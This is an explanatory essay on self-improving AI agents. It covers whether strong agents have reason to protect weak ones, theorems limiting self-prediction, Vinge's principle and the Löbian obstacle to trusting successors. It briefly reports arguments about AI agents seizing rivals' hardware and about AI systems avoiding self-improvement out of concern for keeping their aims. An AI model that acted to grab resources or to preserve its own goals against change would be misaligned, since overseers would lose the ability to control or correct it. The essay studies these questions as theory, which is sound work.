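# Limits of self-prediction in self-improving agents: future relative standing, the protection of others, and long-term planning

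## The argument and the terms it uses

A self-improving agent is one that can change its own program, or build a replacement for itself, to become more capable. People who write about the long-term future of artificial intelligence have asked whether, if many such agents existed side by side, the strong ones would have any reason of their own to treat the weak ones well. One proposed reason is that an agent that cannot tell whether it will later be strong or weak might want rules that protect the weak, because it might come to need them. This is the insurance argument, so called here because a healthy person buys health insurance for a similar reason.

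Suppose five self-improving agents share a fixed supply of computing hardware. On some common measure of power, agent A scores 100 today, its nearest rival B scores 50, and the other three score lower. A could seize B's hardware and nobody could stop it. It could also leave B alone, or go further and back a protective rule, meaning a rule that the strong follow and that limits what they may do to the weak. If A's score doubles every two years and B's doubles every year, they are level at 200 after two years, and after four years B has 800 to A's 400. A has improved fourfold but is now weaker than B. If the doubling times were swapped, A would end the four years eight times as strong as B. What matters to A is therefore its relative standing, which is how its power to get its way compares with that of the agents around it at a given time. A has to decide how to treat B before anyone has seen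 the doubling times.

The insurance argument runs as follows.

1. The agent cares about its distant future.
2. It lives among other agents that also change.
3. Its power to predict is bounded.
4. So it cannot know whether it will later be strong or weak compared with the others.
5. How the strong treat the weak later depends partly on what the agent does now.
6. Protecting the weak costs the agent less than the loss it expects to avoid by doing so.
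7. So it has reason to protect the weak now.

Nothing here depends on A being kind. If the steps hold, they hold for an agent that cares about nobody else.

Repeated self-modification complicates the first premise. An agent that rewrites itself many times may have little in common with its successor, the changed or newly built agent that takes over its aims or its place. The argument works only for an agent that cares what happens to its successors, whether or not it would regard them as itself.

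The fifth premise is about influence. Let q be how much A's support for a protective rule now raises the chance that the rule protects A later. If A's chance of protection is 30% without its support and 35% with it, q is 0.05. If the other agents will act the same way whatever A does today, q is zero and supporting the rule gives A no insurance.

### Where the argument comes from

An early source is *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*, which Michael Bukatin posted as mishka in April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He calls it "initial thoughts". He worries that once AI systems begin to redesign themselves, they will have no particular reason to keep goals that humans imposed on them, so he looks for values that the systems would have their own reasons to keep.

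Bukatin considers a community of superintelligent AIs that improve rapidly and go through several "sharp left turns", abrupt changes that he elsewhere calls drastic self-restructurings. He assumes that the members can communicate, and that they tend to care about preserving their ability to pursue goals and therefore about preserving the community. He expects progress in physics to speed up again, leading the community to experiments and weapons that could destroy all the AIs and everything else. Because the community has a stake in avoiding that destruction, he thinks this aim has a good chance of lasting through repeated redesign.

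That shared interest does little for anyone the community doesn't need. *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) gives the example of a permanent twofold change in the concentration of atmospheric oxygen, which would be a catastrophe for humans but which AI systems should be able to handle without serious problems.

The insurance argument comes from a second line of thought in the 2023 post. Some members of the community may be what Bukatin calls "salient sentient beings", whose subjective experience is continuous and lasts long enough that they come to want to go on existing. Each of them risks the community one day ignoring its interests, since the criteria for whose interests count may change. Bukatin argues that each can minimise that risk by adopting the value of taking the interests of all sentient beings into account.

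Bukatin writes that the value has a good chance of lasting if these beings keep "enough clout" in the community through all its changes. Much depends on this condition, but he gives no argument that it will be met, and he concedes that one cannot even assume in advance that any of the AIs are sentient. In a footnote, he adds that his approach does not address the transition to superintelligence, which might be a period of particular vulnerability. The approach therefore leaves out the years in which agents like A and B would first decide whether to have a protective rule.

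Bukatin's 2023 post contains part of the seven-step argument. It describes agents that care about their future and a community that keeps changing, and it reaches a version of the conclusion. Bukatin calls the sharp left turns unpredictable, but he does not say that an agent cannot foresee its own place among the others. The danger he describes is exclusion, which could happen to a strong agent as well as a weak one. He discusses influence only as the combined influence of all the sentient beings, and he does not weigh drawbacks.

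In a December 2023 comment on the LessWrong post *Unpicking Extinction*, he pointed readers back to his essay and suggested that self-modifying systems could feasibly preserve only a fairly narrow class of properties, mostly ones that do not refer specifically to humans. He did not discuss limits on an agent's foresight there either.

A year later, steps 3 and 4 appear almost as stated above in an appendix that Bukatin added to the 2024 paper on 25 December 2024. He writes that each individual "cannot predict the future trajectory with confidence" and is quite uncertain about its own future capability, status and power relative to others. He concludes that each individual would benefit, "probabilistically speaking", from a world order that strongly protects individual rights and interests. The argument no longer requires sentience, only that the agents persist, have long-term interests and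 together hold a sufficient share of the overall power. He adds that all this assumes a future made up mostly of distinct individuals, and that nobody knows whether it will be.

The remaining premises, about one agent's own influence (step 5) and what it gives up to support the rule (step 6), are reconstructions. The argument needs them because an agent can benefit from a rule without having a reason to help maintain it. A might benefit greatly from a protective rule that the other four agents maintain without its help. Bukatin's answer is that agents with long-term interests should be "willing and able" to maintain the protective order if they hold enough power between them. That may be true of the group and still leave open what any single member gains by contributing.

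### Programs, computable functions and the halting problem

Bukatin does not prove that an agent's foresight is bounded. The closest he comes is a remark in the 2024 paper that any model which includes the world is smaller and less complex than the world itself, so full guarantees are impossible. He is referring to safety guarantees and does not mention an agent's forecast of its own rank. Proofs of limits on foresight come from the theory of computation.

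A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out step by step without judgement. A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with exactly one output, as squaring pairs 3 with 9. A function is computable if some program eventually stops and gives the right output for every input. Squaring is computable, but many functions are not. The standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to work Alan Turing published in 1936.

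The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for a short program with an obvious loop. It is harder for a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, because that program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. A general test for halting would therefore settle that conjecture mechanically, along with every other conjecture that a similar search could refute.

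No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. To prove this, suppose a program H takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". We can use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D first runs H on p with that text as p's input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right. This is a diagonal argument, which builds a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposedly perfect predictor outputs about it.

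The theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. A procedure can still answer correctly for a great many programs and give up on the rest. The theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ distinct states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for such a machine. In practice, 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to step through, so for real machines the obstacle is very often the amount of computation required.

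Each of these limits can apply to A. If A and its rivals run programs, then whether A's successor will ever do something, or whether B will ever find a way to do something, is a question about what programs do. A may also never have seen B's program, which is a simpler difficulty unrelated to Turing.

### Forecasts and expected utility

Being unable to predict something can mean being unable to make an exact forecast or a probabilistic one. An exact forecast gives the single outcome that will occur, such as B overtaking A in the third year. A probabilistic forecast gives the likelihood of each possible outcome, such as a 40% chance that B overtakes A within three years and a 60% chance that it does not. Weather forecasters do useful work with probabilistic forecasts but could not supply exact ones. The proof about halting concerns exact answers, and H fails because it must output either "halts"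 or "runs forever".

The difference matters because a rational agent can act without exact forecasts. The usual account of how it does so is expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each action open to it, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

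The agent then takes the action with the highest total. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as though it were calculating these totals, whether or not it does.

Suppose A is considering an untested rewrite of its own program. Success is worth 10 to it, failure is worth −20, and leaving the program alone is worth 0. If A thinks the rewrite has a 70% chance of success, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and A should go ahead. If A thinks the chance is 60%, the expected utility is −2, and it should not. A doesn't know what will happen in either case, but the difference of ten percentage points reverses the decision.

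The words "cannot know" in step 4 can have an exact reading, that A lacks an exact forecast of where it will stand, or a probabilistic one, which depends on how likely A thinks each outcome is. Whether A puts its chance of ending up weak at one in a thousand or one in two, it lacks an exact forecast. But in an expected-utility sum, the prospect of weakness weighs 500 times as much in the second case as in the first. Bukatin's phrase about predicting "with confidence" fits the probabilistic reading better. The theorems about computation, taken alone, fit the exact one.

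### Which steps people dispute

Step 4, which moves from bounded prediction to doubt about one's standing, is probably the most contested. An opponent can accept every theorem about prediction and still argue that an agent with a large enough lead has little to fear. People who campaign for orangutans, for example, aren't motivated by worry about becoming orangutans. Defenders answer that a lead among agents that rewrite themselves differs from a lead over another species because nobody knows how long a lead among such agents will last.

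In step 5 (influence), A's support today can help A later only if agents that A does not control keep the rule through many rounds of redesign. Bukatin himself raises this difficulty in the 2024 paper. A successor might keep to a rule but care less than its predecessor did about whether its own successors keep to it. And if each round carries the same fixed chance of a drastic failure, failure eventually becomes close to certain. At 1% a round, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after a hundred rounds and 95% after three hundred. His remedy is that the chance per round must fall quickly enough as the agents improve. If it started at 1% and halved every round, the total would never exceed 2%. It is an open question whether competing agents could achieve anything like that.

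People also disagree about the tradeoff in step 6, because it depends on how much a strong agent gives up by restraining itself, how bad weakness would be without the rule, and how large q is.

The second premise places agents among others that keep changing, and people usually assume that these others change by improving themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) objects that AI systems able to improve themselves will likely fear more capable systems, as many humans do, and will therefore try to avoid self-improvement. He allows for exceptions. A system might be able to improve itself but unable to recognise the danger, or it might have solved the problem of making a more capable system share its aims and so could improve itself without risk. Which of these happens depends, he argues, on the order in which AI systems acquire the relevant capabilities.

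## Why an agent cannot predict all of its own behaviour

Step 3 of the insurance argument is that an agent's ability to predict is bounded. Several theorems show that no agent can predict everything it will do, even though its own behaviour looks easiest to predict, since A can read its own program and may never have seen B's. There are three different obstacles. The first is logical, because an agent that learns a prediction of its act can do something else. The second is computational, because working out what a program will do can take as long as running it. The third is physical, because the predictor is part of the world it predicts. People often confuse these obstacles, but a prediction that avoids one may still fail because of another.

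### Acting against a known prediction

Suppose A must choose between seizing B's hardware and leaving it alone, and a screen shows A a forecast of its choice. If A always does the opposite of what the screen shows, either forecast will be false. A needn't be random, or free in any deep sense, for this to happen. A lamp wired to go on when a dial reads "off" and to go off when it reads "on" would make every forecast on the dial false in the same way.

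Even a predictor that allows for A's reaction cannot put a correct forecast on the screen, because the screen can show only two forecasts and A would make either one false. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) gives a diagonal argument of this kind about programs. It works like the proof about halting, with two actions in place of stopping and looping. Let 0 stand for leaving the hardware alone and 1 for seizing it, and let P(p, i) be the action that a supposedly perfect predictor P outputs for program p on input i. We can use P to build a contrary program R which, given a text p, outputs 1 − P(p, p). Given its own text, R outputs 1 − P(R, R). If P is right about R, that output must also equal P(R, R), which is impossible because P(R, R) is either 0 or 1.

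So P(R, R) would have to equal 1 − P(R, R), which is impossible if its value is 0 or 1. P must therefore either predict R incorrectly or run forever when given R as input. If P runs forever, R never acts, because it is waiting for P's output.

A forecast can be correct even after A has read it if the screen shows a probability instead of a predicted action and A reacts gradually. Suppose A's chance of seizing the hardware is 80% if the screen shows 0%, 20% if it shows 100%, and falls in a straight line in between. A displayed forecast of 50% is then correct. The same is true of any reaction that varies continuously with the forecast, because as the displayed number rises from 0% to 100%, the actual chance must equal it at some point. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used similar reasoning to argue that a published forecast of prices or votes could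 be right even though people react to it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that switches abruptly, such as one that always seizes the hardware when the number is below 50% and never does otherwise.

### A program can contain its own description

A program can model its own text without being more complex than itself. A common explanation of these limits, that an agent would have to be more complex than itself to model itself, is therefore wrong about program text. It is based on the image of a map that includes a map of itself, which includes a smaller map, and so on without end.

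In the proof above, somebody hands R its own text. That is possible because, as *Biological arrow of time* (2024) stresses in its version of the same proof, a program's text is also data that a program can read. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that nobody needs to hand it over. Take any computable function f with two inputs, the first a program's text and the second anything at all. Kleene proved that there is always a program e such that, for every input x,

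$$\varphi_e(x) = f(e, x)$$

where φₑ(x) is the output of e on x. In other words, e behaves as f would if someone had supplied e's text as the first input. A programmer can therefore include the instruction "get my own complete text", and some program will carry it out.

The method works in English too:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks."

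Anyone who follows the instruction prints the entire passage, including the quotation. The quoted copy doesn't need a smaller copy inside it, because the reader rebuilds the whole passage from half of it. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text in this way a quine. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use quining to write an agent and its world as two programs that refer to each other.

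A can use its own text to count its instructions, look for errors or run itself. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) sets out why the last is possible: a universal machine can run any machine whose description it receives. But A could also look up its text, run a predictor on it and do the opposite of the output, so full access to its own program makes the contrary agent easier to build.

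The common explanation is partly right, but it concerns the contents of memory. If A has n bits of memory and uses m of them to model its current state, the model can take at most 2ᵐ forms, while the memory can be in 2ⁿ states. When m is smaller than n, the model can't distinguish all those states. The outside world adds to the problem because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent is smaller than the environment that contains it and so can't store an accurate and detailed model of that environment. Bukatin makes a similar remark about models that include the world. These limits don't prevent A from storing its own complete program.

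### How long self-simulation takes

A could try to find out what it will decide by using its own text to simulate itself. If A runs this simulation as part of deciding, the simulated A must also run a simulation, and so on without end, so A never reaches a decision. Turing's 1936 proof contains an early case. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* recounts how his machine examines descriptions of machines one after another until it reaches its own. It then has to work out the result of the process it is already running, so it loops forever.

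A can avoid the circularity by running the simulation separately, so that its decision doesn't wait for the result. But a step-by-step copy on the same hardware finishes no sooner than A does, so A needs a shortcut to predict its decision before making it.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asks whether a shortcut could work for every decision. He starts with agents that have unlimited time. Such an agent might never decide, so the halting problem applies directly, and no program can determine for every agent and every question whether the agent will decide, or what it will decide. Lloyd adds that some decisions remain predictable, but no general method can identify them beforehand.

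Lloyd then imposes a deadline. If an agent hasn't answered within T steps, its silence counts as "no". Prediction is now always possible in principle, because anyone can run the agent for T steps, but Lloyd proves that no general method can always predict the answer within T steps. His proof uses a table with a row for each agent and a column for each question, both numbered, where each cell holds the answer that the agent gives by the deadline. A new agent, g, answers each question k with the opposite of agent k's answer. If a general method could fill in any cell within T steps, g could use it and also finish within T steps (ignoring the small extra work of reversing the answer), so g would have its own row in the table. But on the question with g's own number, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so any general method must sometimes take longer than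 T steps.

This is a form of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, it shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. Lloyd sometimes overstates what it implies. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did, but his proof shows only that a method covering all deciders must *sometimes* take longer than they do. A program that counts to a trillion and then outputs "no" runs for a while, but anyone who reads its code can predict the output at once. Similarly, a chess program's move is easy to predict when only one move is legal, even if the program has an hour to think. The theorem doesn't show how many of A's decisions are this easy to predict.

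The theorem also does little to rule out a predictor that is slightly more powerful than the agent. In a footnote to his essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that the theorem is close to tight. On an input of length n, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. For an input of a million symbols, n^2.0001 is about 0.14% larger than n², ignoring constant factors, which can be large in practice.

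### Wolpert's inference devices

The results so far assume that the predictor is a program. Wolpert drops that assumption in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and asks what follows if we assume only that the predictor is part of the universe. He gives a simpler treatment in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the way someone has configured the device in a history, including the question it is to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Now take some feature of the world Γ, such as the weather in Greenwich at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup x such that in every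 history u with X(u) = x,

$$Y(u) = \text{yes} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

So for "cloudy" there must be a setup that guarantees the right answer to "will it be cloudy?", and the same for "clear". The definition is generous because it also counts answers that are right by accident.

Wolpert's first impossibility result is that every device fails to infer something. The proof shows that no device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is your answer no?". Under that setup, it would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no, which is impossible.

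The result holds for almost any improvement to the device. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, nor does a different set of physical laws. Wolpert notes that the result holds even if the device answers after the event, or if someone puts the correct value into its program. Adding a second device to answer the questions the first gets wrong doesn't help either, because the two devices and whatever chooses between them form one larger device, and the theorem applies to that. Wolpert also proves that, although no device can infer everything, for any single feature of the world there is a possible device that infers it.

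Wolpert's result about pairs of devices is more relevant to A and B. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other. Wolpert illustrates this with two people, Bob and Alice. Someone asks Bob, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and at the same time asks Alice, "Is Bob's answer no?" They can reply in four ways.

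| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Alice |
| yes | no | Bob |
| no | yes | Bob |
| no | no | Alice |

Bob and Alice cannot each infer the other. If they could, each would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer. Those setups can occur together, so both would be right in some history, but in every row of the table one of them is wrong.

The theorem allows Bob to infer Alice infallibly, as long as Alice can't do the same to him. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infallibly infer all the rest. If the five agents are such a group, at least four of them can't infallibly infer what all the others will conclude. The theorem doesn't determine which agent, if any, is the exception.

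The limit on accuracy depends on how likely each combination of setups is. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. He shows that two distinguishable devices can both get arbitrarily close to 1 if the problematic combinations of setups are rare enough. If the setups are statistically independent and each device has two equally likely ones, the limit is much tighter, and the product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4. The devices can then each reach 1/2 by always being right on one question about the other device and guessing on the opposite question.

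### Predictions in a sealed envelope

An agent can't deliberately defy a prediction it hasn't seen. Aaronson uses this to argue that limits on self-prediction matter less than people suppose. If Alice can predict what Bob will do, she can seal her prediction in an envelope for him to open after he has acted. She could also use a cryptographic commitment, giving Bob an encrypted prediction now and the key later, so that he can't read it early and she can't change it. Aaronson thinks reliable predictions of this kind would change Bob's view of himself about as much as hearing them in advance would.

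Alice doesn't face Bob's computational problem either, since she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. Wolpert's theorem also allows one-way inference, so none of the three obstacles prevents B from predicting A. Aaronson concludes that Bob could still be protected from prediction if Alice physically couldn't gather enough information about him without destroying him. That may be a serious difficulty with a human brain, but it is much less of one with a program on an ordinary digital computer, because anyone with access can copy the program exactly. If B obtained A's program and knew its inputs, B could run it on faster hardware and know A's decision before A did.

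A could arrange this itself by asking an operator to run a copy of A on the same inputs and withhold the result until A has acted. A would then learn that its decision had been predictable, but too late to use the prediction.

### Does determinism imply predictability?

Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that nothing in the future would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything. If he was right, every act is predictable in a deterministic world, where the past fixes everything that happens. Philosophers have argued over this inference from determinism to predictability since at least the middle of the last century, usually by considering a contrary agent, which does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. The puzzle is known as the paradox of predictability.

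In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that even if the brain is a deterministic mechanism, a person would not be bound to accept any complete forecast of their own brain's future state. If the forecast ignores the effect of the person believing it, then believing it makes it false. A forecaster could allow for that effect, but the forecast would then be true only if the person believed it, so someone who disbelieved it would not be mistaken. MacKay accepted that an onlooker who did not reveal the forecast might predict the person accurately. Some arguments of this type claim too much. Wolpert objects to an earlier claim that a prediction can't take account of the effect of someone learning it, since engineers who work on adaptive control routinely deal with such effects.

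Michael Scriven tried in 1965 to extend the problem to secret predictions. He considered a predictor with all the relevant data and laws, and a person who is set on defeating predictions and has the same data, laws and computing power. He argued that even if the predictor hides its result, the person can repeat the calculation to learn the prediction and then do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had overlooked how long the two calculations take. The predictor has to work out everything the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations, while the avoider has to reproduce everything the predictor does. Suppose reproducing a calculation always takes an hour longer than the calculation itself. If the avoider calculates for ten hours, the predictor needs eleven, but then the avoider needs twelve, so they can never both have enough time to finish.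 Either can win with enough extra time, so Scriven hasn't described someone whom no predictor could predict.

The reply seems right to me as far as Scriven's conclusion goes, 

but it leaves MacKay's point about announced predictions untouched.

Alvin Goldman argued in 1968 that someone could read a true prediction of their own act in a "book of life" and then carry it out, so telling someone a prediction does not always make it fail. In 2010, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguished predictability from outside the universe from predictability within it. Determinism guarantees that an outside observer could in principle predict everything in the universe, but it does not guarantee that a predictor inside could. This agrees with Wolpert's theorems, which concern only devices that are part of the world. Aaronson is suspicious of determinism without predictability, because no discovery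 could refute someone who insists that every event is already listed in a book only God can read. He therefore prefers to ask whether any machine that obeys the laws of physics could make the predictions.

Nayakar and Srikanth go much further and conclude that free will involves something beyond the physical. Their diagonal argument gives little support to that conclusion, because a contrary agent can be built from just a lamp and a dial, which are entirely physical.

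### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with no wish to defy anybody can also run into trouble if it knows its own action in advance. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10.

To calculate an action's expected utility, an agent needs the probability of each outcome given that action. If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 is already certain that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the agent cannot calculate the expected utility of the better option.

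Agents that reason by proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that has the source code of both itself and its world. The world pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement, which looks plainly false:

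> If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0.

Suppose the statement has a proof. Given enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the statement is true if it is provable, and the agent can prove this implication by studying its own code. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, any system that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

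More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's reasoning contains no error for it to find. However, Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that they biased the example by having the agent take the $5 when its search succeeds, and that with an agent that treats the options more evenly, the outcome depends on the order in which it looks for proofs. They regard the general problem as open, and the less formal version may matter more. An agent that wrongly thinks an option is bad won't take it, so it may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

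One fix researchers have tried is to make the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. As long as its proofs are sound, the agent can then never prove in advance that it will reject a particular option, so every option stays open while it compares them. Being partly unable to predict its next action helps such an agent choose well.

### What agents can still predict

The theorems barely limit probabilistic forecasts. Lloyd notes that any method for predicting decisions must sometimes return a wrong answer or "don't know", but that better methods can keep lowering the failure rate. A can make such forecasts without simulating itself. If it has accepted 930 of the last 1,000 trades of a certain kind, it can estimate its chance of accepting the next one at about 93%, and refine the estimate as it learns what the other 70 had in common. No diagonal argument rules out a forecast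 like this, though it can be badly wrong if A's situation has changed or if A reacts abruptly to the forecast itself.

A can also predict many of its particular acts exactly. If its program passes every outgoing message through a limiter that allows ten a second, A can read the code and prove that it will never send eleven in a second, however complicated the rest of its reasoning is. It can predict that it will make the only legal move in a chess position. It can also make itself easier to predict by adopting a simple rule, such as never touching B's hardware, and giving that rule priority over everything else it computes. Anyone who can read A's program, including A, can then predict that A won't touch B's hardware, without having to simulate the rest of the program. The prediction holds as long as the rule stays in the program, and a self-improving agent can rewrite its program.

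## What an agent can know about a more capable successor

Once A rewrites its program, it has to predict a successor that may be better than A at deciding what to do. A gap in ability creates a difficulty separate from the one raised by the diagonal arguments about self-prediction, which would apply even if the successor were no better.

### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he most wanted to write, about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his account of trying something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know exactly what such a character would think of next, an author would have to be as clever as the character.

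According to Vinge's principle, an agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one in a domain too rich to be solved. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. You don't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves. Its programmers couldn't either, although they had its code.

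The argument is consistent with predicting most of what a stronger player does. Suppose you predict each of their moves with 95% accuracy. Over a 40-move game you will miss two on average, and if your errors are independent, you have about a 13% chance of predicting every move. But two moves better than yours may be enough for the stronger player to win.

The gap in ability has to be a gap in choosing actions. A sprinter is faster than a spectator, but the spectator can still predict that the sprinter will run straight down the lane. The domain also has to be rich, and noughts and crosses is too simple. Anyone who has learned the game properly never loses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. That player might not know which square it would open in, since all nine openings lead to a draw with best play, but could still draw.

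Arbital adds that such exceptions require a domain that is closed as well as simple. Knowing the best moves in noughts and crosses no longer guarantees a draw if your opponent can distract you or bribe the referee. A struggle between A and B over hardware is neither simple nor closed, so the principle should apply.

### Running the stronger program by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objects that Deep Blue is a list of instructions, so a person could carry them out on paper and find its exact move without being good at chess.

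Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who worked through one position every second, day and night, would need over 1,100 years to calculate a single move. Even this person would not be a counterexample to the principle, because someone who could carry out all of Deep Blue's instructions could also play as well as Deep Blue if the opponent agreed to wait. The objection does show that the principle needs a time limit. With that limit, the principle is that the weaker player can't predict all the stronger one's moves in the time available for playing them.

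A can run its successor's program on a computer, which gives it an advantage over a person working through the program by hand. But running the program means building the successor before knowing what it will do. A could sensibly run it in a sealed test environment first, but A would learn only what the successor does with the inputs A thought of. The successor will later receive other inputs, including whatever B does in response.

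### Confidence in the result

Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they expected it to win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets better at chess, an onlooker becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

You can predict the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves that produce it. Arbital illustrates this with an imagined program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the probabilities you would give Deep Blue's moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue picks each with that probability. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs in every position, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

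Your forecasts of single moves don't reflect your knowledge that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to wins. With unlimited computing power, you could work out which moves lead to wins, and your forecasts for the two programs would differ. Without it, you learn from the moves that surprise you. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that it has found something you missed and lower your estimate of your own chances. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

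So A can be confident that a better-designed successor would defeat B as B is today, without knowing how. That is less useful than it sounds, because B may have a successor too. Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on the difference. On the standard scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

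Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and A knows that its successor will gain exactly 400 points. If B stands still, A's expected score rises from 50% to 91%. If B gains 200 points, A's expected score is 76%, and if B gains 600, it is 24%. A knows exactly how much it will improve but still doesn't know whether it will be the favourite. It can't work this out from knowing that both successors will be very good at winning, because they can't both win.

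A can be more confident about results that don't depend on beating B. For instance, both successors will probably keep their power supplies running, whichever is stronger.

### Approving a successor without knowing its acts

An agent that approved only successors whose every action it could predict could never approve one more capable than itself. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* uses the term for reasoning about a cognitive system, often a later version of oneself, whose exact outputs one can't predict. The problem arises even when an agent doesn't modify itself. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what the extra thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning.

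*Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets out the task of making an agent's reasoning about its later versions reliable, even when those versions are far more intelligent.

The basic method is to prove a statement about all the acts a successor might take. A's proof that it will never send more than ten messages in a second is an example, and the proof also holds for any successor that still passes every message through the limiter. Yudkowsky states the method as a rule that an agent should mention its successor's acts only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

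A fixed limiter is a crude safeguard, and A may want the successor to use its own judgement. Let Safe(a) mean that act a will not destroy A's records. A could design the successor to take an act only after it has found a proof of Safe(a) in some proof system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The successor could then take acts that had never occurred to A. To approve this design, A needs to know that for every act a,

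$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)$$

where □ stands for "T proves that". In words, if T proves that an act is safe, it is safe. That looks like the least one could ask of a proof system, but if A also reasons in T, it cannot prove it.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates

The reason is Löb's theorem, which also made trouble for the agent choosing between $5 and $10. For any proof system T that contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, and any statement φ,

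$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where ⊢ means "proves". So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can prove φ outright.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Within T, ψ is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves □φ → φ, the following argument works inside T.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
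2. T also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is mechanical.
3. From these two results, T proves φ.
4. If T proves φ, then φ is true, by the assumption about T. So φ.

This argument shows that if T proves ψ, then φ holds. That conditional is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T can also prove that it proves ψ, so φ follows.

Suppose A could prove in T that every act T proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(a) for every act a, including the unsafe act of wiping all A's records. So if T proves only truths, A can't prove the general claim in T. It can prove the claim for any particular act that T can prove safe anyway, but it would have to consider those acts one at a time, and it can't list in advance everything a more capable successor will think of.

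Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft and called it the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle is only that A can't justify its trust by a proof in the system it shares with its successor. This gives A no reason to think that T is unreliable or that the successor is dangerous. Mathematicians rely without much worry on proof systems that can't prove their own consistency.

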